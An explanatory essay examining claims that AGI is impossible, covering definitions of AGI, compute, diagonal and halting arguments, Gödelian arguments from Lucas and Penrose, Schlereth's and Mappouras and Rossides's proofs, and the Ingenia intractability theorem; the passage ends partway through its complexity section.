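# Is AGI impossible? The mathematical and physical arguments, and the claim that lab leaders privately doubt it

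## What it means to say that AGI is impossible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across a very wide range of tasks, unlike a chess program, which does only one thing. Several companies openly aim to build such a system. Critics claim that nobody can build AGI. They often add that the people who run the AI companies know or strongly suspect this, and keep talking about AGI because the talk brings in money.

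Several writers have argued in detail that AGI is impossible. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) call it "mathematically impossible" because, they argue, nobody can make adequate mathematical models of the processes behind human intelligence. Tim Dettmers, a professor known for methods of running large models on modest chips, bases his argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) on the limits of hardware. Max Schlereth gives what he calls a formal proof in *The Infinite Choice Barrier* (2025).

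A worked-out case for the charge against the executives is harder to find. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) comes close. It calls AGI a vague term and a convenient way to avoid accountability while "tech moguls make off with billions in capital investment". But that alleges self-interest, and people often profit from things they sincerely believe. Dettmers, who is sure that AGI will not happen, instead blames "an echo chamber that rewards belief over rigor", which only makes sense if the people inside it are believers. The claim that executives privately doubt AGI is also logically separate from the claim that AGI is impossible, since an executive could be wrong either in doubting AGI or in believing in it.

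### How developers train a model, and what compute is

Most of the arguments concern systems that companies build in one particular way. A modern AI model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. These numbers start out random, so the output is noise. In pre-training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The program then works out which small change to each parameter would have made the actual next word more likely, and makes that change. It repeats this over trillions of words. Predicting the next word well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the text's subject, so the model learns both.

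Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever tendencies led to a reward. In *Why AGI is impossible* (2026), the mathematician David Bachman attributes the recent gains in programming to consistent rewards, since code either does what it should or it doesn't. Training is a search through possible settings of the parameters. Developers don't write the resulting skills in by hand, and they find out what the model can do by testing it.

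Compute is the amount of calculation that all this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them one addition or multiplication. For the pre-training of an ordinary language model, engineers use a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of words read

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment it reads. Roughly two of these go into making the prediction and four into working out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). Ten times as much text would raise that by one order of magnitude, to about 6 × 10²⁵.

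Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better training methods. If a new method reaches the same error with a third of the calculation, adopting it has the same effect as tripling a company's stock of chips. If a company uses four times as many FLOP as last year, with methods three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. Arguments from scarcity have to account for efficiency gains, because a shortage of chips or electricity limits only physical compute.

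### Five claims under one word

In mathematics, "impossible" has a strict meaning. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines an impossibility theorem as one showing that no one can solve a particular problem, or set of problems, as described. The survey separates limits on deduction from limits imposed by finite memory and computing power. It lists more than forty results that bear on AI, many of them about whether people can predict, verify or control a system. None rules out AGI, and the survey assumes that intelligent behaviour is computable. In the dispute over AGI, people use "impossible" more loosely, for at least five different claims.

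The most sweeping claim is that no algorithm, meaning a finite set of instructions a machine can follow, could achieve general intelligence. Schlereth holds this view and says explicitly that better engineering and more computing power would make no difference. Such arguments usually depend on finding an undecidable problem within general intelligence, meaning one that no algorithm answers correctly in every case, however long it runs.

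A more modest claim is that a suitable algorithm exists but finding it would take too much computation. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues announced a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that it is possible in principle, but the computation required grows so fast with the size of the problem that large cases are out of reach. Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof fails, but added that he had not proved the opposite.

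Another claim is that physics rules out AGI. In a forum comment, Dettmers wrote that the brain packs in computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer people will ever design, using about 20 watts. Silicon at that density would overheat, and even with perfect cooling nobody could manufacture it. Taken by itself, this rules out a silicon brain the size of a head, but not a warehouse of chips that draws megawatts.

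Calling AGI impossible can also mean that physics allows it but the resources to build it will never be available. *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI*, an essay in Nautilus, makes this argument against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted 100-gigawatt computing clusters. The essay argues that building them would require changing the entire world economy, because nobody can raise the output of one high-end product without also raising the output of every component that goes into it.

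The weakest claim is that the current approach will fail, or that AGI will not arrive by a given date. *The AI Race*, an article in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, argues that current neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. It requires AGI to have, among other things, a long-term memory of past problems and solutions, so that the system does not repeat its mistakes. Even if current networks lack such a memory, another design might have it.

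Support runs down this list and not back up. If no algorithm could do the job, then no budget and no training method would help, and every forecast date is wrong. But a long wait for a grid connection is evidence about when a data centre will open; it has no bearing on what is computable. If neural networks stopped improving tomorrow, that would count against neural networks. (The order is a little rough in the middle. An algorithm too expensive to find by learning might run happily on an ordinary computer if somebody came upon it another way.)

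Landgrebe and Smith follow this rule themselves. They discuss the flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of programming ability. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that such tests cannot establish general intelligence. They add that it would be a mistake to take the flaws as proof of their thesis, which covers every machine anyone will ever build.

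Their thesis is hard to classify. They call it mathematical, but they claim that nobody can obtain a model of the brain, not that the brain's workings would be uncomputable once known. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they have shown at most a practical impossibility with current mathematics, not a logical one.

### Which AGI?

Bachman's change of position is an unusually clear example of how much the answer depends on the definition. He had written that he believed AGI was possible, defining it as the ability to do anything a human might do at a computer terminal. A week later he published an essay titled *Why AGI is impossible*. The machines had not changed, but he had decided that "anything" includes fine art, which can never supply a consistent reward for training because professionals do not agree on what is good. He now proposes to count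 only tasks on which professionals do agree, and on that definition he is optimistic again.

The most cited definition of AGI is in OpenAI's charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this standard and still fail at some valuable work, and the standard changes with the economy. In *parrotrobot's Shortform*, the forum writer parrotrobot shows why a changing standard is a problem. More than half the people in England once worked in agriculture, and machines have since taken over most of that work, but nobody would say that farm machinery outperforms humans at most valuable work, because the economy shifted to other activities. So it matters whether the definition counts today's work or the work that remains valuable after AI has spread.

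Dettmers uses a stricter definition, under which true AGI can do everything humans do, including physical work. He complains that people in the San Francisco Bay Area leave the physical part out. Sceptics are not the only ones to define AGI this broadly. *Taking AGI Literally* (2026) also defines it as the ability to do every task that any human can do, with a robot for the physical ones, and predicts economic effects without precedent in human history.

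Schlereth uses "AGI" to mean a system with "universal cognitive competence". He begins with a definition he attributes to OpenAI and others, a system that performs all cognitive tasks at or above human level, which is already stronger than the one in OpenAI's charter. His theorem concerns an even stronger standard, a policy whose answers stay close to the best possible answer for every problem in an infinite space. No person has ever met that standard, and *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) concludes that humans are not general intelligences in this sense. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that universal competence is mathematically impossible if the class of problems is unrestricted, because the class then includes undecidable problems. It also argues that if the class is restricted until success is achievable, the success is due to the restriction and "universal" no longer means anything.

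A fourth requirement is novelty. In *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, Mappouras and Rossides (2025) ask whether an algorithm can produce functions that were not already in the system's design or training data. They take their definition of AGI from earlier work and think it best captures what the leading developers mean by the term.

Suppose a system can do essentially every job that a person can do remotely by computer, without supervision and better than trained staff, and that such jobs make up 60 percent of all economically valuable work. The system cannot guide a robot well enough to rewire a house. It sometimes makes mistakes, and all its abilities come from its design and training.

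| Definition | What it demands | The imaginary system |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Passes, counting by today's economy |
| Dettmers | Everything people do, physical work included | Fails, because of the house |
| Schlereth | A near-optimal answer to every problem | Fails, as people do |
| Mappouras and Rossides | Functions absent from the design and training data | Fails on a strict reading of "absent" |

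A proof that no AI can satisfy Schlereth's definition would not rule out this system or its effects on the labour market. The system's failure at physical work might also be temporary. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do remote work could probably operate robots too, once somebody had built them.

By looser standards, AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told George Musser, for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions, and that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme has five levels of AGI, according to an overview of definitions by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The lowest level requires only the ability of an unskilled human, so anyone who calls AGI impossible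 under this scheme has to specify which level they mean.

### The argument from the brain

The commonest reply to every claim of impossibility is brief:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. The human brain produces general intelligence.
3. Therefore some physical system can produce general intelligence.

This argument is hard to reject if AGI is defined by what people can do. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is physical and describe themselves as strict materialists. The argument fails under Schlereth's definition, which makes the second premise false.

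The argument also doesn't show that a computer could have general intelligence. That requires a further premise, usually the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, named partly after the physicist David Deutsch, which says that a universal computing machine can simulate any finitely realisable physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture and that nobody could ever obtain the model needed for the simulation. Without such a premise, one can accept all three lines above and still hold, as the physicist Roger Penrose does, that the brain does something no algorithm can. The argument doesn't refute Dettmers's point about silicon either, since a brain is not made of silicon.

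The argument also does not show that people can build such a system. Evolution produced brains over a very long time, without anyone understanding them, and human engineers may or may not achieve the same result.

Whether AGI is possible is also a separate question from how to build it. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) assumes that humans are generally intelligent and that other general intelligences, including artificial ones, are possible in principle. But it argues that training ever larger networks on ever more data is the wrong way to build one. AGI also need not copy the brain. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a person's behaviour, which means producing it by the same internal steps, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any steps. Most AI researchers, in his view, want only simulation, and it would be enough for a machine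 to perform somewhere within the range of human ability.

As for when, the premises were as true in 1850 as they are today, so no date follows from them.

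## Arguments from incompleteness and undecidability

In the 1930s Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved that no fixed set of rules and no computer program can settle every mathematical question. Some philosophers and mathematicians have since argued that these theorems show that machines cannot match the human mind. The theorems are not in doubt. The dispute is over the premises about people, or about the decisions people face, that each argument adds to reach a conclusion about AGI.

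Faster hardware does not change these limits. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) gives the textbook definition of a computable function, based on Turing's idealised machines, and notes that programs in a language such as Python or C can compute the same functions if time and memory are unlimited. A language model is also a program, so it cannot solve a problem that no algorithm can solve.

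Most definitions of AGI take people as the standard. If an argument from incompleteness or undecidability uses only facts equally true of people and programs, it would also show that people are not generally intelligent. To avoid this problem, the argument has to rest on a specific thing that people can do and programs can't, with evidence that people can do it.

### The diagonal step

Suppose somebody offers a numbered list of programs, P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on. Each takes a whole number and always finishes with a whole number as its answer. Against Professional Philosophy's *Artificial but not intelligent* (2023), an essay on a philosophy website, uses a simple rule for building a function that the list has missed:

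f(n) = Pₙ(n) + 1

To work out f(n), run program number n on the number n and add one. With three sample programs it looks like this:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ (always answers 5) | **5** | 5 | 5 |
| P₁ (squares the input) | 0 | **1** | 4 |
| P₂ (adds 7) | 7 | 8 | **9** |
| f | 6 | 2 | 10 |

The function f differs from P₀ at input 0, from P₁ at input 1, and from every later program Pₙ at input n. If a computer could print a complete list of the programs that always finish, another program could use the list to compute f. That program would also always finish, so it would have to be on the list. But f differs from every program on the list, so no computer can print such a list.

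*Creativistic Philosophy* (2026), a later essay from the site Against Professional Philosophy, concludes that every algorithm covers a limited set of patterns and that no universal algorithm covers them all. This is right about algorithms, but it fails as an argument against AGI because nobody has shown that a person covers all possible patterns either. Stepping outside the list is also mechanical, because the rule for f is one line of code, and a program that receives a list can apply it as easily as a person can.

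### The halting problem

An obvious repair is to list all programs and skip the ones that run forever. That requires identifying which ones run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

1. Suppose there is a program called HALTS. It takes the text of any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether that program would eventually stop on that input.
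2. Write a second program, CONTRARY, which takes the text of a program and asks HALTS whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, CONTRARY goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, CONTRARY stops.
3. Run CONTRARY on its own text. If HALTS predicts that it will stop, it loops forever. If HALTS predicts that it will loop forever, it stops.
4. HALTS is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

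This is the diagonal step again. CONTRARY looks up what each program does with its own text, and does the opposite.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to properties of what programs compute, such as whether a program tests for prime numbers. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, explains that no general procedure can tell whether a given program has such a property, provided that some programs have it and others don't. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves this by showing that any such procedure would solve the halting problem. Given a program p and an input x, one can build a new program that first runs p on x and, if that finishes, tests for primes. The new program is a prime tester if and only if p stops on x, so a procedure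 that recognised every prime tester could also be used to tell whether p stops on x.

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that can decide, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial behavioral property, such as correctly identifying prime numbers. Programs with that property still exist, and programmers have proved many prime testers correct.

### Gödel's theorem

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic fails to prove some true statement about whole numbers. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules, precise enough for a computer to check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

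Incompleteness follows from the fact that no program can solve the halting problem. If a formal system proved only truths and could settle every question of the form "does program p stop on input x?", a computer could answer any such question by going through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one that settled it. That would solve the halting problem, so any formal system that proves only truths must leave some of these questions open.

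Gödel's own proof produces a specific sentence. He assigned numbers to statements and proofs, which turned "this is a proof of that" into a claim about arithmetic. He could then construct a sentence G that is true exactly if the system, call it F, contains no proof of G. If F did prove G, it could also verify that the proof exists, and would thereby prove that G is false. A consistent system can't do both. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true. (Showing that F cannot disprove G either takes a slightly stronger assumption, or a refinement that J. Barkley Rosser found in 1936.)

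The "if" in that last step matters a great deal for what follows.

### Lucas and Penrose

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas built the best-known argument from Gödel to the mind in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). In premises:

1. A machine that reasons about arithmetic follows fixed rules, so its conclusions are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, there is a sentence G(F) that the machine cannot prove.
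3. A person who understands Gödel's theorem can see that G(F) is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot.
5. The same goes for every machine, so no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

Lucas's argument is at least of the right kind, because it names an ability that people are supposed to have and machines to lack, but premise 3 is a problem. Gödel proved that G(F) is true if F is consistent, so a person has to know that F is consistent to conclude that G(F) is true. *An Effective Procedure for Computing "Uncomputable" Functions* (2013) reports the philosopher Hilary Putnam's objection that Lucas cannot prove that F is consistent. F can usually prove the conditional statement too, so proving that statement gives a person no advantage over the machine.

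Hardly any mathematician worries about the consistency of ordinary arithmetic, but the argument depends on the consistency of whatever system captures all of a person's mathematical reasoning. Experts have been wrong about the consistency of far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few logical laws. In 1902, when his second volume was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that those laws led to a contradiction in a few lines. W. V. Quine published a system in 1940 that Rosser soon found to be inconsistent.

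In 1950, before Lucas wrote, Turing raised the related point that the theorem limits machines that never make mistakes, while people make many. Lucas answered that human contradictions are like malfunctions, because people give them up when somebody points them out, whereas an inconsistent formal system would go on to prove anything. But a program can also withdraw a claim when it runs into a contradiction. Language models often contradict themselves, and nothing forces them to deduce every falsehood from a contradiction.

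In 1962, C. H. Whiteley applied the same test to people with a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so. If this limit counted against a mind, it would count against Lucas's. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that Lucas's argument shows something much weaker, roughly that if people are machines, they cannot both find out which machine they are and prove that it is consistent.

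Penrose revived the Gödelian argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and reworked it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Bui (2025) quotes its central step in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*. Suppose a mathematician can prove exactly what a formal system F can prove, and she assumes "I am F". She trusts her own reasoning, so she infers that F proves only truths. She should then also trust F′, which is F together with the assumption "I am F". F′ has its own Gödel sentence, which she can now see is true. But F′ was meant to prove everything she could conclude from that assumption, and it can't prove this sentence. Penrose concludes that she is not F. Bui argues against the Gödelian argument in an appendix, despite thinking that present neural networks will never become AGI at any scale.

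David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction already follows from the assumption that she knows her own reasoning is sound, whether or not she is a machine. Giving up that assumption resolves the contradiction and loses little, since nobody has a proof that their own reasoning is sound. Penrose limits his claim to results that mathematicians regard as unassailable after they have weeded out the errors. That helps with careless mistakes, but less with errors like the one made by Frege, a careful logician who wrongly thought a law was safe enough to build on.

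Gödel himself was more cautious. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind will ever solve. He leaned towards the first but didn't think his theorem settled the matter.

### The physics Penrose needs

If the brain obeys physical laws that a computer can simulate, then a computer could in principle reproduce whatever a mathematician does, and something in Penrose's argument must be wrong. Penrose accepts this inference but holds that his argument is sound, so he concludes that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate. There is no obvious candidate in known physics. Quantum computing doesn't qualify, because quantum computers compute the same functions as ordinary computers, though some of them much faster. Penrose therefore proposes a new theory in which gravity makes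 quantum states collapse in a non-computable way. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff propose that this collapse occurs in microtubules, protein tubes inside cells.

Much of the debate concerns whether delicate quantum states could survive in a warm, wet brain. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that they would last at most 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neurons work over milliseconds, ten orders of magnitude longer. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions and arrived at 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. Even if Hameroff is right, this would establish only ordinary quantum effects, which a computer can simulate. Penrose's argument also requires that the collapse of these states be non-computable and that neurons exploit it to produce mathematical insight. No experiment has found a non-computable process in nature.

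The position still has defenders. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) draws on Penrose and Hameroff, among others, to argue that computation alone can never fully replicate human intelligence. The argument depends on consciousness having real causal power over the physical world, which the paper takes earlier work to show is "at least possible". The argument therefore establishes only that its conclusion is possible. Having causal power also doesn't make something non-computable, since a thermostat has causal power too. The paper grants that in many practical settings the output of language models is indistinguishable from that of competent people. If AGI is defined by the work it can do, this concedes much of the case that it is possible.

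If Penrose's whole argument were correct, it would rule out AGI on a computer but not in other kinds of device. Penrose allows that people might one day build a machine that uses the same physics as the brain.

### Schlereth's Infinite Choice Barrier

Max Schlereth says his argument needs none of this physics. He self-published his papers on open archives and presents them as formal proofs. In May 2025 he announced *The Infinite Choice Barrier* with three theorems: that an algorithm cannot get beyond its own symbols, that it cannot compute a new conceptual framework, and that statistics breaks down in open-ended situations. Schlereth (2025) then rebuilt the case on computability theory, information theory and algorithmic complexity, and each part starts from sound mathematics.

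The central theorem concerns policies, meaning programs that give an answer to every problem in some infinite space. Schlereth claims that every policy will be arbitrarily far from the best answer on some problem. The proof sketch appeals to Rice's theorem. Whether a policy is near-optimal everywhere is a non-trivial property of what it computes, so it is undecidable. Schlereth concludes that no policy is near-optimal everywhere, but this doesn't follow. It is also undecidable whether an arbitrary program tests primes correctly, yet programs that do so exist. And if every problem in the space has the same best answer, a program that always prints that answer is perfect. To rule this out, one has to assume that the best answers are uncomputable, and then it is true by definition that every program gets some of them wrong. Whether the decisions people face are like that is the question in dispute.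 *The Relativity of AGI* uses Rice's theorem more carefully, to show that no computable procedure can certify in every case whether a system is an AGI, not even a procedure that the system runs on itself. It adds that this is no argument against progress in AI.

Schlereth argues that a program has a finite stock of symbols and cannot produce one outside it, so a program trained on Newton's physics could never arrive at relative time. The premise is true, but the conclusion assumes that a new concept needs a new symbol. New ideas are usually new arrangements of old symbols. Einstein, for example, wrote his 1905 paper in ordinary German with ordinary mathematical notation. Similarly, a program with one set of rules can write and run another program that follows different rules.

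The part about entropy concerns heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. Wealth and the returns on start-ups are typical examples. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, and Schlereth argues that it becomes infinite when an exponent α is 1 or less, so that learning never converges. In one summary he writes the distribution as p(x) ~ x^(−α). Taken literally, with α at most 1, this isn't a probability distribution at all, because the probabilities add up to infinity instead of 1. A kinder reading is that the chance of exceeding x shrinks in proportion to x^(−α). The average is then infinite for α ≤ 1, as the textbooks agree, but the entropy is not. Take α = 1 and a smallest value of 1, which makes the density 1/x²:

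entropy = ∫₁^∞ (1/x²) ln(x²) dx = 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits

Some distributions have infinite entropy, but a heavy tail of this kind isn't enough to produce it. A program can still learn about a distribution whose average is infinite. The median in this example is 2, which a program can estimate well from a modest sample.

The third part uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A short program can print a million zeros, but almost certainly not the results of a million coin tosses, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. These results are standard, as is the proof that no algorithm can compute the complexity of every string. Schlereth, posting on the forum Hacker News as ICBTheory, adds the claim in *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible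 (3)* that many real problems, especially those that involve social meaning, are incompressible and therefore unlearnable by any finite algorithm.

His argument depends on that premise, which is probably false. If social situations had no patterns shorter than a complete description of each one, children could not learn manners from examples. His favourite example, relativity, is also a counterexample, because it compresses an enormous number of observations into a few short equations. A reader of ICBTheory's post pointed out that a machine could also memorise the human solution to the occasional problem that really is incompressible.

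Most of the objections in that thread apply the argument to people. One reader noted that nobody has shown humans to be near-optimal on an infinite number of tasks, since humans don't do an infinite number of tasks. Several offered the human brain as a counterexample. One also cited AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, as evidence that AGI is possible, but AIXI is itself uncomputable, which weakens that evidence.

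Schlereth has replied to readers that people evidently make such leaps, and that he need not explain how. He allows that people may still be wrong, but this holds them and programs to different standards. A program fails if it answers even one problem poorly, while a person succeeds by sometimes having a good idea. If a program may also be wrong, it can answer any question. One of his own illustrations is an AI that faces an emotionally awkward question, weighs more and more considerations and never replies, though a reader remarked that ChatGPT just gives an answer.

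In 2026 Schlereth reported that he had verified a version of the argument with Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. Coq can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms its user enters, but not that a real decision, such as choosing a career, satisfies those axioms.

### Can an algorithm do anything new?

Mappouras and Rossides also argue that AGI is impossible, basing their case on creativity. They define AGI as the ability to innovate in a field in a way that unlocks "new and previously unknown functional capabilities" in it. They set out to prove that an algorithm can show only the functional capabilities present in its initial form, and combinations and permutations of them. They conclude that no AI model can be truly creative in science, engineering, art or sport.

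What the theorem rules out depends almost entirely on what counts as already present. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind described in 2017, started with the rules of chess and no knowledge of how to play well. It played against itself, and within hours it was stronger than the best existing chess program. Its skill was present from the start in the sense that it followed from the code, the rules and some random numbers. The theorem holds in that sense, but it doesn't rule out important discoveries, because a program that discovered a cure for cancer would also have had the cure "present" in it. If a skill counts as present only when the program can already use it, AlphaZero is a counterexample, since anyone who played against it before its training could have confirmed that it lacked the skill.

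Allowing combinations makes the theorem weaker still. Every program is a combination of a few elementary operations. Given unlimited time, a page of code can generate every possible program and run each one, a little at a time. If that counts as combining existing capabilities, the theorem excludes nothing that a computer could do.

If the human brain works algorithmically, the theorem applies to Einstein as much as to AlphaZero. Relativity was then either already present in him or a combination of things that were, even though he was born with a genome of about three billion letters and a brain that couldn't yet do any physics. A commenter on the forum post *AI is not enough* says that, as far as anyone knows, whatever people come up with, however creative, is in some sense the product of algorithms. Anyone who thinks human creativity is different must also assume that brains do something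 non-algorithmic, which a theorem about algorithms can't establish. Mappouras and Rossides end by discussing what their proof means for the origins of human intelligence.

### Unsolvable in general, solvable in most cases that matter

Undecidability rules out only a program that is right in every one of infinitely many cases. A program that is right nearly always, or that sometimes answers "don't know", doesn't violate any theorem. In the 2000s Microsoft researchers built a tool called Terminator that proves that driver code will finish running. Because the halting problem is undecidable, there are programs Terminator cannot handle. It was still useful, because people write software to work and seldom write anything resembling CONTRARY.

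The smallest Turing machines provide a good illustration. There are about 17 trillion possible machines with five internal states and two symbols, and in 2024 an online collaboration called bbchallenge determined which of them eventually stop when started on a blank tape. Of those that stop, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps. Computer programs settled almost all the cases, and people worked out arguments for a few stubborn ones. The same year, enthusiasts found a six-state machine, nicknamed Antihydra. Whether it stops depends on a number problem that no mathematician then knew how to solve. People had no special ability to see the answer and got stuck at about the same point as their programs.

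Undecidability also has little bearing on matching human performance for a more general reason. Any finite set of questions is decidable, because a program can look up the right answers in a table. All the people who have ever lived have together met only a finite number of situations, so a table could in principle hold the best human response to each one. Nobody could build this table, because it would be absurdly large and somebody would have to fill it in, but these are practical limits, which fall outside computability theory.

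## The argument that learning human-level intelligence is computationally intractable

Complexity theory studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, which computability theory leaves out. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use it to argue that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. They accept, for the sake of argument, that thinking is a form of computation, but conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

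### NP-hardness and reductions

Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some method solves every instance of it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size. For a problem with n yes-or-no unknowns, a method that needs n³ steps takes 27 million steps when n is 300, which a laptop can do in less than a second. Trying every combination of answers takes 2³⁰⁰ steps, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which no computer will ever finish.

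The standard example of a problem that seems intractable is satisfiability, or SAT. An instance of SAT is a list of conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Carol comes", and the question is whether any guest list meets all of them. Checking a proposed guest list is quick, but nobody knows a method that always finds a valid one quickly when one exists.

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

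The usual way to show that a new problem is NP-hard is to reduce a known NP-hard problem to it. A reduction is a fast procedure that turns each instance of the known problem into an instance of the new one with the same answer, so a fast method for the new problem would also solve the known one quickly. The reduction has to start from the known problem, because turning the new problem into SAT would show only that a good SAT solver can handle the new problem.

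NP-hardness describes the worst case. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve SAT instances with a million unknowns, because the instances they meet have structure their programs can exploit.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

To make their claim precise, van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D. Each sample is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Strings of zeros and ones encode both, and n is the length of the string for s. For each situation, the set B_s contains the human-like behaviours, and the larger set B contains all possible behaviours. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is this:

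*Given:* a whole number K and a way of sampling from D.

*Find:* a program, at most K bits long, for an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. The terms δ(n) and ε(n) only have to be non-negligible, which means at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large.

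This is a very low bar. Suppose there are two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, with n = 300 and d = 2. Then A has to be right only 50.0011 percent of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's training method has to produce such an A only once in 90,000 attempts. She also has error-free data and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if her problem is intractable, the messier problem real developers face must be at least as hard.

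### Many situations, few examples

The variety of human situations is not what makes the problem hard. If 300 yes-or-no features describe a situation, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible situations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could collect an example of each. But if the right behaviour depends on a single feature, such as whether it is raining, there are only 300 rules to choose from, and each random example eliminates about half of the wrong ones. After 20 examples, the chance that any wrong rule remains is about 1 in 3,500.

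More complicated rules can be easy to learn too. Suppose the right answer is "yes" exactly when an odd number of features from some secret subset are present. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible subsets, far too many to try one by one. But each example gives one equation about the subset, and a computer can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, a systematic method for solving simultaneous equations. With 320 random examples, the chance that any wrong subset also fits is at most one in a million.

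Whether someone can learn a rule from examples depends on the rule's structure and on whether their method suits it.

### The proof of the Ingenia Theorem

The Ingenia Theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies a source of random strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, along with a length limit k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

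- **Perfect:** some fast program of at most k bits predicts the label correctly every time.
- **Chance:** no program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For large n, this is barely better than tossing a coin.

The task is to find out which case holds. The two cases could hardly be further apart, but telling them apart is NP-hard. The argument then runs as follows:

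1. Suppose that some fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
3. Run M on samples from this source, and test the program it produces on fresh samples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. If M succeeds once in n² attempts, n³ attempts will almost certainly include a success.
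5. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance". This is almost always correct, because in the chance case no program that short could have done well.
6. So M would provide a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Since that problem is NP-hard, M would also provide a fast method for everything in NP. If no such method exists, neither does M.

Both the procedure and the proof that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard involve random choices. The theorem therefore has to assume something slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, which is that no fast method can solve all NP problems, even if it may use random choices and occasionally be wrong. Computer scientists widely believe this too.

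Hirahara proved the NP-hardness result in 2022, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. He starts from the problem of deciding whether a small set of variables can make a given logical formula true. He treats each variable as a person who holds one share of a secret bit, and arranges the shares so that a group can recover the secret only if its members' variables make the formula true. He then locks each share with its own long random key. The string contains all the locked shares, and its label is the secret bit.

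The examples that make learning hard are, in effect, encrypted messages. A short program can predict every label if a small group can recover the secret, because it needs only that group's keys. But if only large groups can recover it, the program needs many keys. Random keys can't be compressed, so a short program can't contain enough of them and can only guess.

### What the length limit does

Hirahara points out that finding a rule that fits the examples is easy on these instances. Gaussian elimination does it, because the label follows an odd-or-even rule like the one above. The hard part is deciding whether a short program can express the rule.

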